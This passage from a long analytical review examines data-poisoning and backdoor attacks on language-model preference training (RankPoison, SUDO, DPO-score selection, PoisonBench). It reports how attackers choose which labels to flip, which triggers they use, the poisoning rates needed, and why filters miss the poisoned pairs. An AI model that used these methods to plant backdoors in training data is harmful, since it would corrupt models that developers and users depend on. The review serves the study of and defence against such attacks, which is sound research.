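
The advantage over random flips held up in other tests:

- With LLaMA-13B, 73.7% of answers were longer than the clean model's, against 64.9% for random flips.
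- On the harmlessness part of Anthropic's preference data, random flips left the average length almost unchanged, at 42.5 tokens against 42.3 for the clean model. RankPoison raised it to 55.1.
- In an attack that favoured exclamation marks instead of length, they appeared in 76.3% of the poisoned policy's answers, compared with 1.7% of the clean model's.

The best evidence for this view is the test on Anthropic's data, where the attack on length worked only when the attacker carefully chose which labels to flip.

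The attack still needed many flipped labels even when they were chosen carefully. With 1% of the preference pairs poisoned, neither method made the policy's answers longer than the clean model's more than half the time. RankPoison needed at least 3%, or about 9,900 labels in a dataset of this size. Its effect weakened above 5% because the quality filter left too few pairs with large differences in length.

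### The "How" backdoor

In the backdoor version, the attacker wants the policy to write longer answers only to questions containing the trigger word "How", and flips labels only on those prompts.

| Policy | Length, "How" questions | Length, other questions | Longer than clean, "How" | Longer than clean, other | Harmful, "How" | Harmful, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 65.3 | 62.3 | n/a | n/a | 1.9% | 8.5% |
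| Random flips | 67.1 | 61.3 | 45.9% | 37.6% | 9.7% | 19.6% |
| RankPoison | 80.8 | 71.1 | 70.2% | 54.4% | 2.6% | 14.3% |

RankPoison lengthened answers to "How" questions by about 16 tokens. It also lengthened answers to other questions by about nine, so more than half of the effect appeared without the trigger.

The leak seems to have started in PPO. On prompts without "How", the poisoned reward model scored the longer answer higher in 44.3% of test pairs, close to the clean model's 43.6%. On prompts with "How", the poisoned model did so in 64.8% of pairs, compared with 32.9% for the clean one. The reward model had therefore learned to treat the two kinds of question differently, but the policy had only partly done so. The policy uses the same parameters for every answer, and questions beginning with "How" are much like other questions, so rewarding longer answers to one kind probably lengthens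 answers to the other.

A backdoor is supposed to stay hidden until the trigger appears, but this one also affects answers to prompts without the trigger. It is closer to a general bias towards long answers that "How" strengthens. A developer might still miss it. Wang and colleagues could measure the leak because they had a clean policy for comparison, but a developer without one might attribute slightly long answers to the length bias already common in RLHF. The rise in harmful answers to ordinary questions, from 8.5% to 14.3%, would be harder to dismiss.

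The choice of trigger also limits what an attacker could do. Ordinary users would set this one off all the time, which suits someone trying to run up bills, but a secret jailbreak would need a rarer trigger.

### Promoting a single answer with 0.3% of the labels

*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the lowest poisoning rate in this debate. It shares four authors with RankPoison. Its attacker uses no trigger and tries to make the reward model score one target answer above or below others. The paper introduces two families of methods for choosing which labels to flip.

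The gradient-based methods estimate how the trained reward model would change if the attacker altered each label slightly:

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\delta} = -H^{-1}\,\frac{d\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}}{d\delta}$$

Here $\delta$ is the changes to the labels, $\theta$ is the reward model's parameters, $\mathcal{L}$ is its loss and $H$ is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The attacker combines this formula with the effect of each parameter on the target's score to find which labels matter most, then flips those. But $H$ has a row and a column for every parameter, so the calculation is impractical for a model with billions of parameters.

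The rank-by-distance methods are much simpler. To promote a target answer, the attacker flips the labels on the pairs whose rejected answer is most similar to the target. Similarity can be measured by how close the answers' scores are under a clean reward model, or by how close the answers are in the model's internal representation of text.

Wu and colleagues used only rank-by-distance on their language model, a LLaMA-7B reward model trained on 30,000 harmlessness pairs. Flipping 0.3% of those pairs, about 90 labels, made the target answer win 100% of its comparisons. They had chosen the answer that the clean reward model scored lowest, so this was a hard case. *SAFER* (2025), a paper on interpreting reward models, wrongly credits the 0.3% result to gradient-based methods as well.

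Wu and colleagues attribute the result largely to the dataset, which has relatively few distinct prompts and answers. Many pairs contain answers identical or close to the target, and a small number of flips can change most of the evidence about it. They ran the language-model test only once because of its cost. The attacks in their other tests needed far more flipped labels. Even with 10% of the pairs poisoned, the best attack succeeded only slightly more than half the time on two of the three simulated robots.

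They did train a policy, though not with only 0.3% of the preference pairs poisoned. With 1%, 3% and 5% poisoned, the policy chose the target response 93%, 93.5% and 99% of the time, compared with under 1% without the attack. The target was a single response picked at random, which may have been easier to promote than the lowest-scoring one. This is good evidence that roughly 300 well-chosen flips can change what a policy learns in reinforcement learning. However, the attack only made the policy favor one response, which is far less than a universal jailbreak.

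### How far selection can cut the number of flips

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, looked for the fewest flips that would produce a given reward model. If the features are fixed, the labels affect the result only through a sum of feature differences like the $\Delta\psi$ above. A large dataset contains many sets of flips with nearly the same sum, so an attacker can look for the smallest set. In simulations, this search began to save flips once there were about five times as many pairs as features.

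They applied the method to RankPoison, starting from a 5% poisoning rate and training the models with DPO. It removed between 8% and 30% of the flips. The largest reduction, to a poisoning rate of about 3.5%, came on Anthropic's data with the small model Phi-3.5-mini, but it also halved the attack's effect, with answers 27% longer than the clean model's instead of 55%.

### Filters that look for suspicious labels

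Wang and colleagues also tested a simple defence, which was to remove the 5% of preference pairs with the highest training loss and retrain. They expected flipped labels to be hard for the reward model to fit. The share of answers longer than the clean model's fell from 73.1% to 65.3%, but the share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%.

The quality filter probably explains why so much of the attack survived. RankPoison flips pairs whose answers have similar safety scores, and a pair with equal scores has a loss of 0.69 whichever answer is labeled "chosen". The largest losses come from pairs where the reward model scores the rejected answer much higher, and many of those labels may not have been flipped. Removing those pairs could have made the reward model learn less about safety.

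Wu and colleagues tried three defences on their language-model attack, including a similar filter, and none had much effect. In both papers, the researchers gave the filters an advantage that a real developer would lack by setting the number of pairs to remove based on how many labels they had flipped.

### Why selection mattered less for SUDO

Choosing the most harmful pairs hardly helped Rando and Tramèr corrupt the reward model, which seems to contradict this view. But their attacker had less to gain from choosing, because honest labels never contradicted the flips on SUDO prompts. "How", by contrast, appears in just under a quarter of the prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF, so flipping 5% of all the labels meant flipping more than a fifth of those on "How" questions. The remaining labels on those questions were honest and still contradicted the flips.

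Random flips also suited the SUDO attack better than RankPoison's attack, which rewards longer answers. In harmlessness data the rejected answer is usually the more harmful one, so almost any flip rewards harm, whereas a random flip rewards length only if the rejected answer is longer. RankPoison clearly beat random flips on Anthropic's harmlessness data, which the SUDO experiment also used, so the dataset doesn't explain the difference.

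Careful selection therefore matters most to an attacker who can only rank answers and has to compete with honest labels. But RankPoison requires access to the whole preference dataset, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. It does not require a clean reward model. When they used a public moderation model for the quality filter instead, 75.7% of answers were longer than the clean model's and 8.3% were harmful. The same moderation model counted the harmful answers, so the 8.3% figure may be too low.

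An annotator can easily see which of two answers is longer, but cannot rank thousands of pairs that other people are labelling. Wu and colleagues point out that only 70 annotators labelled the full PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, so four dishonest ones could poison nearly 6% of it. But they would have to corrupt every label they gave, so they could not choose which ones to flip. If an annotator labelled a tenth of the data and flipped only the best 5% of those pairs, as RankPoison does, the poisoning rate would be 0.5%, well below the 3% that RankPoison needed.

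Wu and colleagues found that success fell only slowly in their robot and Atari tests as the attacker saw less of the dataset. It is unclear whether this would hold for a language model. People who store the data or run the training are best placed to choose among all the labels. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes such an attacker, a dishonest training platform that flips labels on pairs about a chosen topic.

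## The view that direct preference training is the weak point

In the SUDO experiment, most of the poisoning's effect on the reward model did not carry over to the policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In June 2024 Pathmanathan and colleagues argued that this makes DPO easier to attack, and they reported a working backdoor from flipping only 0.5% of the labels. How much of that result is due to DPO depends on how they chose the labels.

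### How a flipped pair acts on the policy

Under PPO, the policy has to generate a harmful answer before a corrupted reward model can reward it. Suppose a well-behaved policy does so on one triggered prompt in a thousand. In one pass over the roughly 2,100 triggered prompts of the 5% run, it would generate about two harmful answers, which gives PPO very little to reinforce.

A policy trained with DPO writes nothing during training. Each preference pair already contains both answers, and Rafailov and colleagues show that a training step moves the policy's parameters in the direction

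$$\beta\;\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_l)-s_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ is the change in parameters that raises a quantity fastest, so the term in square brackets raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ in front is a weight between 0 and 1 that is large when the policy's scores contradict the label. Flipping the label makes the harmful answer $y_w$, so training favours it no matter how unlikely the policy was to write it.

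The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, though, so it can fall while both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected one falls further. This happened without an attacker in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), which trained two chat models on unsafe prompts. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. DPO moved probability away from the preferred refusals, and the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. A flipped pair thus doesn't guarantee that the policy will write the attacker's answer. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, the models that had learned the poisoned preference acted on it for only 30% and 7% of test prompts.

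### Choosing flips by their DPO score

Pathmanathan and colleagues used the weight in the formula to decide which labels to flip. They trained a policy by DPO on the clean data, then computed a *DPO score* for every pair:

$$g = s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)$$

With its honest label, a pair carries the weight $\sigma(-g)$. With the label flipped, it carries $\sigma(g)$, just as in the reward-model calculation for SUDO. The pairs with the highest scores are therefore the ones whose labels would weigh most once flipped. (The paper's formula attaches the name "DPO score" to the weight of the honest pair, which would rank the pairs the other way round. The text makes clear that the attack takes the pairs with the widest gap.)

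The attacker then appends the trigger to the prompts of the top-ranked pairs, swaps their labels and leaves the rest of the data unchanged. The developer trains a new policy on the poisoned dataset.

That fresh policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so at the outset all its scores are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight alone can't explain why high-scoring pairs make better poison. A simplified policy suggests a fuller explanation. If the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of its features $\psi$, plus a constant for each prompt, the score becomes

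$$g = \beta\,(\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})\cdot\Delta\psi$$

where $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ holds the reference model's parameters and $\Delta\psi$ is the difference between the two answers' features. A high score means that the answers differ strongly in the qualities that clean training taught the policy to favour. In harmlessness data, those are mostly the qualities that make an answer safe. By the result of Yang and colleagues, flipping such a pair therefore pushes hard in the opposite direction.

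### What 212 chosen flips achieved

Pathmanathan and colleagues followed the SUDO study closely, using the same 42,537 harmlessness pairs and putting the trigger at the end of the prompt. They trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, updating only a small set of added weights in each. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A rating of 2 means the answer is guarded and general, and a 4 means it contains plainly prohibited material.

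The table gives the results for Llama 2 after five passes over the data. The clean-reward gap is how much the trigger changed a clean reward model's scores.

| Share of preference pairs poisoned | Label flips (approx.) | GPT-4 rating, random flips | GPT-4 rating, chosen flips | Clean-reward gap, random flips | Clean-reward gap, chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 43 | 2.30 | 2.28 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
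| 0.5% | 212 | 2.26 | 3.42 | 0.08 | 2.46 |
| 1% | 425 | 2.20 | 3.46 | 0.36 | 2.95 |
| 4% | 1,701 | 3.43 | 4.24 | 3.02 | 5.55 |
| 5% | 2,127 | 2.93 | 4.32 | 4.26 | 5.80 |

Flipping 0.5% of the labels at random had no visible effect, since the rating of 2.26 is no higher than the one at 0.1%. Flipping the same share chosen by score raised the rating to 3.42, a level that random flips reached only at 4%. Choosing the labels therefore cut the number of flips needed for Llama 2 about eightfold, although the 212 chosen flips were somewhat less effective than the 1,701 random ones when measured by the clean reward model.

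Choosing which labels to flip reduced the number of poisoned pairs needed by less in the other two models. With 0.5% of the pairs poisoned, chosen flips produced a clean-reward gap of 1.62 in Mistral and 2.49 in Gemma, about half the gap from random flips at 4% (3.01 and 5.25). At 1%, chosen flips produced gaps of 4.57 and 5.00. A chosen flip therefore had about the same effect as four random ones in Gemma and somewhat more than four in Mistral, and the claim that 0.5% is enough fits Llama 2 best.

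### Training length and beta

Five passes over the data is a lot of training. After two passes, the 212 chosen flips had raised Llama 2's rating to only 2.09, compared with 1.99 for random flips. The rating rose to 2.61, 2.96 and 3.42 over the next three passes. A developer who stopped after two would have had a nearly clean model. Stopping then would not have helped at higher poisoning rates, since chosen flips at a 4% rate produced a rating of 4.18 after two passes. It also would not have helped with Gemma, where the backdoor from a 0.5% rate was already at about full strength.

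Pathmanathan and colleagues also varied beta, the setting that limits how far the policy moves from the reference model. In Llama 2 with 4% and 5% of the pairs poisoned, a lower beta gave a stronger backdoor. The same poisoned label can change what the policy writes far more when beta is low, because beta scales the score. To open a one-point gap between the scores of two answers, training has to multiply their relative odds by $e^{1/\beta}$. That factor is about 7 when beta is 0.5 and about 22,000 when beta is 0.1, the value in their main experiments.

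### Comparing DPO with PPO

According to the abstract of the published version, *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), PPO needs at least 4% poisoned data, while DPO needs only 0.5%. The 0.5% comes from flipping selected preference labels and the 4% from flipping labels at random. DPO also trained for up to five passes, while PPO trained for one. Because of these differences, the figures don't show that DPO is eight times easier to poison. The 4% is also slightly too low, since the SUDO backdoor appeared only at 5%.

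Pathmanathan and colleagues themselves report that DPO was no weaker than the other method when both were poisoned with random flips, which took hold at around 4% to 5% in each case. When they poisoned 10% of the pairs at random and trained one model with each method, the clean reward model gave similar results for both.

Their case against DPO rests on the narrower claim that choosing pairs by their reward gap makes an attack more effective against DPO but not against PPO. They suspect that PPO's two stages of learning weaken an efficient attack. The evidence about PPO is thin, however. Rando and Tramèr ran PPO on chosen pairs only at a 3% poisoning rate, and neither team trained a policy with PPO on 212 well-chosen flips.

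Newer evidence from random label flips favours the view. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, poisoning 2% of the pairs gave a 100% attack success rate under DPO, while poisoning 5% had almost no success under PPO. DPO may well be more vulnerable than PPO, but the popular pair of figures doesn't measure the difference.

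### What the attacker has to know

Like RankPoison, this attack needs the whole dataset, which a crowdworker doesn't have. It also needs a copy of the model trained on the clean data. Someone who publishes a preference dataset has the data, but would have to guess which model a developer will train.

The guess matters because each model ranks the pairs differently. Pathmanathan and colleagues compared the top 0.5% of pairs for their three models. Llama 2's list had almost nothing in common with the other two, while Mistral and Gemma shared 22%, or about 47 of 212 pairs. Two random lists of that length would share about one pair. An attacker might therefore use an open model to choose which labels to flip when targeting a similar closed model, but the researchers didn't test such an attack.

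More elaborate ways of choosing which pairs to flip worked no better than the simple score. One method ranked pairs by the projection of their gradients onto the dataset's average gradient, which only improved on flipping pairs at random. Spreading the flips across different kinds of request didn't help either.

Flips chosen by score were also easier to find than random ones. In a Mistral model with 5% of the pairs poisoned, discarding the tenth of the data with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the flips chosen by score, presumably because the policy had fitted those pairs unusually well, but few of the random flips. Discarding the tenth with the highest loss missed most of the poisoned pairs.

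### Flips without a trigger

Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried to make Mistral harmful on all prompts, with no trigger. In this attack, even label flips chosen by score had less effect than random flips with a trigger. The attacker had to choose and flip 25% of the labels, more than 10,600, to match the effect of flipping 50% at random. Flipping half the labels at random removes all their information about which answer is better, which is close to having no safety labels.

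Without a trigger such as SUDO, honest labels can counteract the flipped ones. Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that developers should check both prompts and labels for tampering.

An attack through ordinary user feedback had a similarly modest effect. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) trained a model with DPO on 2,000 preference pairs, 10% of them poisoned to plant a piece of information. The model gave the planted answer in 11% of multiple-choice responses and 5% of open-ended ones.

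### Rewritten answers and swapped labels

Results from three models of similar size can't show whether the weakness is general. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. They posted the benchmark in October 2024 and published it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. They trained each model with one pass of DPO, and the trigger in the main tests was the question "What do you think?" at the end of the prompt. The benchmark's eight scenarios cover two kinds of attack, which require the attacker to have different powers.

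*Content injection* makes the model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. The attacker used GPT-4o-mini to revise the chosen answers in 3% of Anthropic's preference pairs (roughly 4,800) so that they mention the target, and left the labels unchanged. An annotator who only ranks answers could not do this, because it requires editing the text.

*Alignment deterioration* makes the model less helpful, truthful, honest or obedient to instructions. The attacker writes no answers and only swaps the labels on 3,098 pairs, 5% of the UltraFeedback dataset. Fu and colleagues picked pairs whose answers were about equal in overall quality but differed widely on the trait under attack. In the helpfulness scenario, the chosen answers after the swap averaged 2.43 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.34, while their overall scores were 14.15 and 14.35. RankPoison uses much the same method to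 hide its flipped labels.

The table shows a selection of the models. For content injection, it gives the percentage-point rise in the share of triggered answers that name the target, averaged over the four targets. For helpfulness, it gives the drop, in points, in an automatic quality score when the trigger is present. Both changes are relative to a clean model.

| Model | Content injection, rise in mentions | Alignment deterioration, drop in helpfulness |
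|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 8.0 | 35.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.0 | 49.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 78.3 | 53.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 54.0 | 55.8 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 2.3 | 38.0 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.7 | 49.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 66.9 | 39.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 12.0 | 46.5 |

Model size gave no reliable protection. Larger Qwen-2.5 models were mostly easier to manipulate into mentioning a target, but larger Yi and Llama 2 models were harder. The helpfulness attack usually did more damage in larger models, partly because they were more helpful to begin with and so had further to fall.

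The two attacks also differ in which models resist them. Yi-1.5-9B almost never inserted a planted name, yet swapped labels lowered its helpfulness score by 49 points, from roughly 60. Making a policy less useful seems to be easier than making it write a particular word, even when DPO trains it directly to write that word. Swapped labels reduced helpfulness by at least 21 points in all 22 models, but never reduced honesty by more than 12.

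Results varied as much within a model as between models. In Llama-2-7B, the Trump attack raised the share of triggered answers that mentioned Trump by 96 percentage points, while the Tesla attack raised the share that mentioned Tesla by only 4. Results also depended on the trigger. In Llama-3-8B, the Tesla attack raised that share by 6 points when the trigger was "What do you think?" and by 97 when it was "SUDO".

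In one of the benchmark's side experiments, SFT was more vulnerable than DPO to poisoning with a narrow target such as a brand name, which counts against calling DPO the weak point. When Fu and colleagues planted the same kind of content during SFT instead of DPO, mentions of the target rose by an average of 86.4 points rather than 3.6 in the small model Phi-2, and by 95.3 rather than 42.5 in Llama-3-8B.

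### How the effect grows with the poisoning rate

Fu and colleagues varied the share of poisoned pairs from 0.01% to 5% and found a log-linear relation:

$$\log f = a\,r + b$$

Here $f$ is the share of triggered answers that name the target, and $r$ is the poisoning rate. For Tesla in Llama-3-8B, $a$ is 143.37 and $b$ is −7.41, so raising $r$ by one percentage point multiplies $f$ by about 4.2.

They take this as a sign that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially, but their own formula suggests otherwise at low poisoning rates. It predicts that Tesla will appear in 0.06% of answers with no poison, 0.12% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, 0.25% at 1%, and 4.5% at 3%. The share of answers grows by repeated multiplication, but it starts so low that it stays small until the attacker controls several per cent of the data.

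The formula is also only a rough guide. For Qwen-1.5-14B, it predicts that about 6% of answers will mention Tesla at a 3% poisoning rate, but the main test measured a rise of 65 percentage points.

### Other ways of training directly on preferences

Several related methods that also train the policy without a separate reward model share DPO's weakness. Fu and colleagues ran the alignment deterioration attack on Llama-2-7B with five methods, including DPO. Averaged over helpfulness and harmlessness, the score fell by 30.0 points under DPO and by between 27.6 and 28.6 under three of the others. It fell least, by 22.7 points, under IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the two answers instead of widening it without limit.

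One of the near-identical results came from rDPO, a version of DPO designed to cope with wrong labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) offers a likely reason. It tested NR_DPO, a method that corrects for label noise, and found that its strong results against random flips did not carry over to targeted ones. The correction assumes that errors are independent, which isn't true of an attacker's flips.

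### Triggers the model had never seen

Fu and colleagues also added a line stating the current year to every prompt. The clean pairs carried 2022 or 2023, and the poisoned 3% carried 2024 or 2025. After training, Llama-3-8B scored about 63 for helpfulness with any year from 2020 to 2023, but 27 with 2024. It also scored low with 2026 (28) and 2027 (32), which had not appeared in training. The model had learned a boundary between earlier and later years instead of two separate triggers, so blocking the exact triggers in the data would not have removed the backdoor.

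Fu and colleagues present this as a proof of concept for *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well during training in order to pursue other aims later, but nothing in the results indicates that the model had aims of its own. The training data rewarded bad answers after a certain date, and the model generalised from the dates it had seen. The set-up also gave the attacker unusual control over the prompts, because the clean 97% had to carry dates as well, and an annotator controls only the prompts he or she writes.

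## Why a backdoor in the reward model may not reach the policy

In the SUDO experiment, Rando and Tramèr had to flip about ten times as many labels to corrupt the policy as to corrupt the reward model. Several things could account for the difference. The policy may write harmful answers so rarely that the reward model seldom rewards one. The KL penalty may keep the policy close to its starting point. PPO training may include too few triggered prompts, or the reward model may score harmful answers only slightly above safe ones. The policy's answers may be so unlike the labelled ones that the reward model scores them differently. Or RLHF may be robust to wrong labels.

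No theorem establishes whether a backdoor in the reward model will reach the policy. Yang and colleagues showed how flipping a label changes a reward model's training, but they point out that the effect on the final policy also depends on the reinforcement learning algorithm, the KL penalty and the kind of policy. Their guarantees for a simple form of DPO therefore don't apply to RLHF with a separate reward model.

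### What the KL penalty allows

As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy under a KL penalty weights each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every answer to a triggered prompt is either harmful or safe, and that the poisoned reward model scores harmful answers $d$ points higher. If the SFT model writes a harmful answer with probability $p_0$, the best policy writes one with probability $p^*$, where

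$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{d/\beta}$$

The table gives $p^*$ for a lead of two points. The numbers are invented and describe no real model.

| Beta | Starting probability 0.001% | Starting probability 0.1% | Starting probability 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007% | 0.7% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 0.05% | 5% | 74% |
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 44% | 98% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 96% | 99.9% |

If the harmful answer has a two-point reward lead and a starting probability of 0.1%, lowering beta, the penalty's weight, from 0.5 to 0.2 raises its probability from 5% to 96%. The penalty can stop a backdoor or have little effect on it, depending on a setting developers choose for other reasons. Anthropic's early assistant used a weight of 0.001, at which a two-point lead would make the harmful answer nearly certain from almost any starting probability.

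The penalty may still have mattered for SUDO, since Rando and Tramèr tuned it. They also added a term to the PPO objective that rewards the policy for predicting ordinary text from a pretraining dataset, which also tends to keep the policy close to where it started.

### Rare answers earn few rewards

The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion, but PPO can learn only from answers the policy writes. If the policy starts with a 0.1% chance of answering a triggered prompt harmfully, the 2,127 triggered prompts in the 5% run would produce only about two harmful answers, and roughly one run in eight would produce none. With a beta of 0.2, the best policy would answer harmfully 96% of the time, but PPO would have almost no harmful answers to learn from.

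The same toy model shows how slowly training would start. Let $p$ be the current probability of a harmful answer, and let training adjust its log-odds, $z = \log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. Leaving out the KL penalty, the average score $J$ rises with $z$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z} = p\,(1-p)\,d$$

With a two-point lead, that slope is 0.002 when $p$ is 0.1% and 0.5 when $p$ is 50%, so the push towards harmful answers starts out 250 times weaker than it later becomes. While $p$ is small, it grows approximately as

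$$p(t) \approx \frac{p_0}{1 - p_0\,d\,t}$$

where $t$ is the amount of training on triggered prompts. Four-fifths of the way to the point where the denominator reaches zero, $p$ has risen only from 0.1% to 0.5%. Soon afterwards it shoots up.

A process like this would produce a sharp threshold even if nothing special happened to the reward model. A 4% poisoning rate supplies four-fifths as many triggered prompts as a 5% rate, yet Rando and Tramèr saw a backdoor only at 5%. The example matches their results exactly only by coincidence, but its general shape fits them, and it also fits the backdoor that appeared at 3% after a second pass of PPO. The number of triggered prompts therefore matters mainly because each one is another chance for the policy to happen to generate a harmful answer.

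Other attacks succeeded where the policy could easily produce the answer the attacker wanted. In BadGPT, there were only two possible verdicts, so the policy probably gave the wrong one fairly often before PPO. RankPoison rewarded longer answers. Any policy's answers vary in length, so some could always earn the extra reward.

An attacker may be able to get around this obstacle by using a shadow model, a stand-in for the model under attack. Guo and colleagues used one to build the poisoned data for a jailbreak backdoor, which they planted through automatically checked rewards. With a good shadow model, an attacker could check in advance which prompts ever draw a harmful reply.

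### Reward variance and small score gaps

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers the problem more generally, although it does not study poisoning. It defines *reward variance* as the variance of the reward model's scores over the current policy's answers to a prompt. This variance is high when the reward model gives clearly different scores to answers the policy is likely to write. In the toy example, it equals $p(1-p)d^2$, which is 0.004 when the harmful answer has a probability of 0.1% and 1 when it has a probability of 50%.

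Low reward variance provably slows reinforcement learning, however accurately the reward model ranks answers. If $V$ is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as $V^{-1/3}$. A reward model that misranks nearly every pair can still train a policy quickly if it scores one good answer far enough above the rest. The time needed is then at most proportional to $1/p_0$, where $p_0$ is that answer's starting probability. The proof of this second result covers only a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every answer, but the toy example has the same dependence on $1/p_0$.

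Two SUDO reward models with almost equal accuracy led to very different policies. This may be partly because accuracy measures only which answer scores higher, while PPO also depends on how much higher it scores and whether the policy ever writes that answer.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory by training the language model Pythia-2.8B against several reward models, using RLOO, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO. After one pass over the data, the rise in the training reward had a correlation of 0.98 with reward variance and −0.93 with the reward model's accuracy on answers from the dataset. The negative correlation is partly due to one reward model that they designed to rank every pair correctly but give all the answers similar scores. The policy trained against it improved slowly.

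Still, the theorem doesn't prove that SUDO had to fail at a 4% poisoning rate. $V$ is an average over all prompts, 96% of which had no trigger, so it could have been high even if the policy learned almost nothing from the other 4%.

The rarity of harmful answers is a more convincing explanation than small score gaps. In the toy example, doubling the harmful answer's score lead doubles the initial push from PPO, while raising its starting probability from 0.1% to 5% makes the push 47 times stronger. Rando and Tramèr's reward models became more confident in their errors as the poisoning rate rose, so wider gaps may well have helped at a 5% poisoning rate. But their plots use normalised scores, so they don't show how large the gaps were compared with beta.

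### Answers unlike the labelled ones

The SUDO reward models learned from answers by Anthropic's much larger models but then scored text written by LLaMA-2. To measure the effect of such a mismatch, Razin and colleagues trained one reward model only on pairs of the policy's own answers and another only on other models' answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset.

| Reward model trained on | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers | Reward variance |
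|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's own answers | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| The dataset's answers | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |

The reward model trained on the dataset's answers did much better on an ordinary test, but it was less accurate on the policy's own answers and had half the reward variance. If poisoned reward models behave the same way, the accuracies in the SUDO study overstate how strongly the trigger affected the answers that PPO used. Rando and Tramèr calculated those accuracies from labelled pairs, and a reward model that reverses its ranking of such pairs when the trigger is present might not clearly prefer the worse of two half-refusals by LLaMA-2.

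In the SUDO experiment, the policies' answers probably differed less from those the reward model was trained on, because Rando and Tramèr had first trained the policies to imitate the chosen answers from the same dataset. Nobody has isolated the effect of this difference by comparing a poisoned reward model trained on the policy's own answers with one trained on answers from another source.

Razin and colleagues also found that which reward model worked best depended on the starting policy. A poisoned public reward model might therefore plant a backdoor in one developer's model and have little effect on another's.

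### Best-of-N finds rare answers more easily

Best-of-N training uses only the ranking of answers, so it selects a top-scoring harmful answer whether it leads by a hundredth of a point or by ten. A small reward gap therefore can't keep the backdoor from reaching the policy, and the rarity of harmful answers is a smaller obstacle than under PPO.

In the illustration with 32 answers per prompt, a harmful answer with a probability of 0.1% appears at least once in 3% of batches. If the reward model always picks it and the policy copies the selected answers perfectly, the policy will be harmful 3% of the time after one round, 64% after two, and close to 100% after three. Real training doesn't meet these conditions exactly, but repeated selection can still make a rare answer common.

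Baumgärtner and colleagues trained their policies this way, also with 32 answers per prompt, after injecting their ready-made preference pairs. They ran 24 attacks, trying to make the policy mention each of six targets either positively or negatively on each of two datasets. They counted 18 of the attacks as successful because the wanted mentions increased over the rounds and appeared in answers to at least 10% of test prompts.

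Attacks that aimed for positive mentions of a target affected the policy most. After three rounds, the policy produced these mentions for at least 95% of test prompts with all six targets on one dataset and with four of the six on the other. No attack that aimed for negative mentions reached 95%, and in five of them the policy produced the intended mentions for at most 3% of test prompts.

Success depended on both the SFT model and the reward model:

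- Every attack succeeded if the SFT model already produced the wanted mention in more than 5.3% of its samples.
- Attacks failed when the reward model preferred the poisoned answer to the originally chosen one in fewer than 82.8% of test pairs. The one exception was negative mentions of Coca-Cola on Anthropic's data, where the reward model managed 71.4% and the policy still reached 11.2%.

The second threshold is high because a poisoned answer has to outscore up to 31 other answers. A reward model with only a moderate preference for the target would often select a different answer.

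Baumgärtner and colleagues' attack had an advantage because they poisoned the SFT data as well as the reward model's data. They infer that an attacker who could poison only the reward model would probably need a target that the clean language model already mentions more than 5.3% of the time. That is a reasonable guess and fits the explanation based on rare answers, but they did not run that attack. Their attack also had no trigger, so the policy could earn the reward on every training prompt, whereas the SUDO trigger appeared in only a few per cent of prompts.

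One experiment approximated the reverse case, in which only the SFT data is poisoned. A clean reward model chose among answers from the poisoned policies, and it rarely chose one that mentioned the target until most of the answers did. A clean reward model can thus suppress a habit that the policy learned from SFT, so the paper suggests using separate sources for SFT and preference data.

### Poisoning the starting model as well

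If the main obstacle is that the SFT model rarely gives harmful answers, an attacker should be able to remove it by training the model to give them when the trigger appears. Sanderson and colleagues tested this in June 2026 on Llama-3 8B and on the 1.7B, 4B and 8B Qwen3 models.

Their SFT data consisted of 20,000 general instructions and 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. To poison it, they took some of the harmful requests, added an ordinary sentence asking for an honest answer, and replaced the refusals with compliance. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, gave an attack success rate above 90% before any preference training. For the next stage, they used Anthropic's harmlessness pairs, flipped the labels of randomly chosen pairs, and added the same sentence to the prompts in those pairs.

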